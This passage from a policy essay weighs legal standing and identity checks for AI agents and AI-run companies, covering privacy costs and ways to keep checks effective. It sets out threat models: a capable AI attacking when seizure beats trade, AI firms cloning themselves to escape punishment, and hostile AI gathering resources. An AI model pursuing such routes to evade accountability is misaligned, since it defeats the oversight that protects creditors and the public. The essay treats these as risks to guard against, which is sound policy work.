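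A standard model of repeated dealings captures the main idea. Suppose an AI system gains *g* from trade in each period and values each later period at a fraction *δ* of the one before. The total value of continued trade is:

*g* ÷ (1 − *δ*)

If *g* is 10 and *δ* is 0.9, trade is worth 100. Assuming that an attack would end all future trade, the system does better by keeping the peace as long as it could not gain more than 100 by attacking. The argument could fail for a much more capable system, which might be able to seize far more than it could earn through trade.

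The assumption that an attacker loses its future trade also depends on others recognising the attacker. Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, reports two researchers' warning that AI-run companies could hold corporate rights and still escape accountability by cloning themselves. If a copy can keep trading under a new name, punishing the original is a weak deterrent.

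Arbel and colleagues offer a partial answer. A copy starts with nothing and needs money and computing power, and the A-corp loses whatever it gives the copy. An illicit copy would find it hard to buy computing power if sellers preferred customers with legal standing or were required to accept only those customers. So legal standing works as a safety measure only if sellers check credentials, and its supporters need identity checks at least as much as its opponents do.

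Human ownership causes a further difficulty because, as Arbel and colleagues acknowledge, an owner could take all of an A-corp's money and leave its AI managers with little to lose. They suggest that owners might choose to let the AI systems spend some of the money on their own goals, as a kind of salary. It is unclear how many owners would pay for goals they might not share.

Others worry that A-corps would give a hostile AI system the resources it was waiting for, or that AI systems would come to own much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can seize assets they can see and that governments can tax A-corps. Both replies assume that governments remain stronger than the companies they regulate.

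A trial proposed for Delaware may produce some evidence. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) describes a sandbox, or trial supervised by regulators, in which an AI agent could sign contracts, own property and be sued through a legal entity. Such a trial is reasonable if each entity has a named human, a cap on its assets and an end date. It would provide more evidence about how these entities treat suppliers and creditors than about how a very capable system would behave, because a regulator could close any entity at will.

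### Privacy and people without documents

Even a well-justified check burdens some people. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people, many of them children, have no official proof of identity. Researchers at the University of Maryland estimated from a 2023 survey that about 2.6 million adult US citizens had no government-issued photo identification. The FDIC found that 4.2 per cent of American households, about 5.6 million, had no bank account in 2023.

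Identity checks explain only part of the last figure, because households more often told the FDIC that they could not meet minimum balances or did not trust banks. But people without identity documents are often poor too, and each new check that relies on an earlier one by a bank or state excludes them again. If shops began to refuse agents without a registered owner, people who could not register would also be unable to buy from them through an agent.

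Other ways of proving identity can reduce this burden. American notaries may accept the word of a credible witness, and EU law gives legal residents, including asylum seekers and people with no fixed address, a right to a basic bank account. A register of agents could likewise let a known person or organisation vouch for someone, perhaps with lower spending limits.

Privacy is harder to protect, because a record of what someone's agent buys, reads and signs may reveal more than a bank statement. Arbel and colleagues would copy card payments, where the shop learns that the card is valid and only the bank knows the customer. Blycha and colleagues would keep names out of the public register and have an independent operator run it. Under either design, the body that matches codes to names would be an attractive target for thieves and governments.

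Courts may have to limit who can see such records. In 2015 the US Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles rule that made hotels show their guest records to the police on demand, because it gave hotels no chance to seek review before complying. The purposes of an identity system can also expand. India's Supreme Court stopped private companies from requiring Aadhaar, the national identity system, but Blycha and colleagues note that later changes allowed voluntary use and then, in 2025, let private firms use it for authentication with government approval. A law that creates a register of agents should therefore state what officials may not use it for.

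For now, these drawbacks count against requiring every agent to be registered. A student's agent that compares train fares should not need an entry in a government database. The case for registration is much stronger for agents that control companies, move large sums or rent a great deal of computing power.

### How to preserve a check

Officials can formally keep a check and still lose its effect on AI agents, for instance by moving it online or exempting more people from it. Three measures would make this less likely.

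The first is a purpose written into the law. A statute on company registration could say that one of its aims is to ensure that an identifiable natural person answers for each company's acts. A stated purpose can affect later decisions about exemptions. When US regulators exempt a bank from the customer identification rule, they must consider the purposes of the anti-money-laundering law, which do not include restraining software. If Congress added that purpose, regulators would have to consider it too, and a court could ask whether they had.

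The second is an impact review before an office digitises or relaxes a check. Governments already do this for other interests. US agencies must analyse how many of their rules affect small businesses, and EU law requires a similar assessment before an organisation processes personal data in risky ways. For a check that might restrain AI agents, a review could ask:

- Which step currently needs a human being, and what does that step prevent?
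- Could software complete the new version without anyone who answers for the result?
- How often could an applicant try again, and at what cost?
- Whom does the old version exclude, and whom would the new one exclude?
- If the change removes a useful obstacle, what could replace it at a lower cost to honest users?

Such a review might have changed FinCEN's February 2026 order, which reduced how often banks must identify a company's owners. A reviewer could have accepted the reduction on the condition that a named human confirm once a year that they still control the company. Honest firms would have kept most of the benefit of fewer checks.

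The third measure is to make one body responsible for monitoring the checks. A bank supervisor and a company registrar each see only their own part, and neither has a duty to ask what an agent could do by combining the two. In Britain, AISI could do this, since it has already built a simulated identity check. In the United States, NIST has relevant expertise. The body should have a right to comment before an office changes a check, but not to veto the change, because the office also has to consider cost, fraud and access.

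The body's first job would be to measure how often agents pass the checks, with the consent of the banks and registries involved. The tests would need to be large, because even if agents failed 300 independent attempts in a row, the body could say with 95 per cent confidence only that their success rate was below about 1 per cent (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). It should publish the rates but not the methods, and repeat the tests when much better models appear.

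A stated purpose can also give an office an excuse to keep a check that is no longer justified, because the office can call an inconvenient form an AI safety measure. The law should therefore require the body to recommend removing checks as well as keeping them. It should also make each check lapse as a control on AI agents after a few years unless the evidence still supports it.
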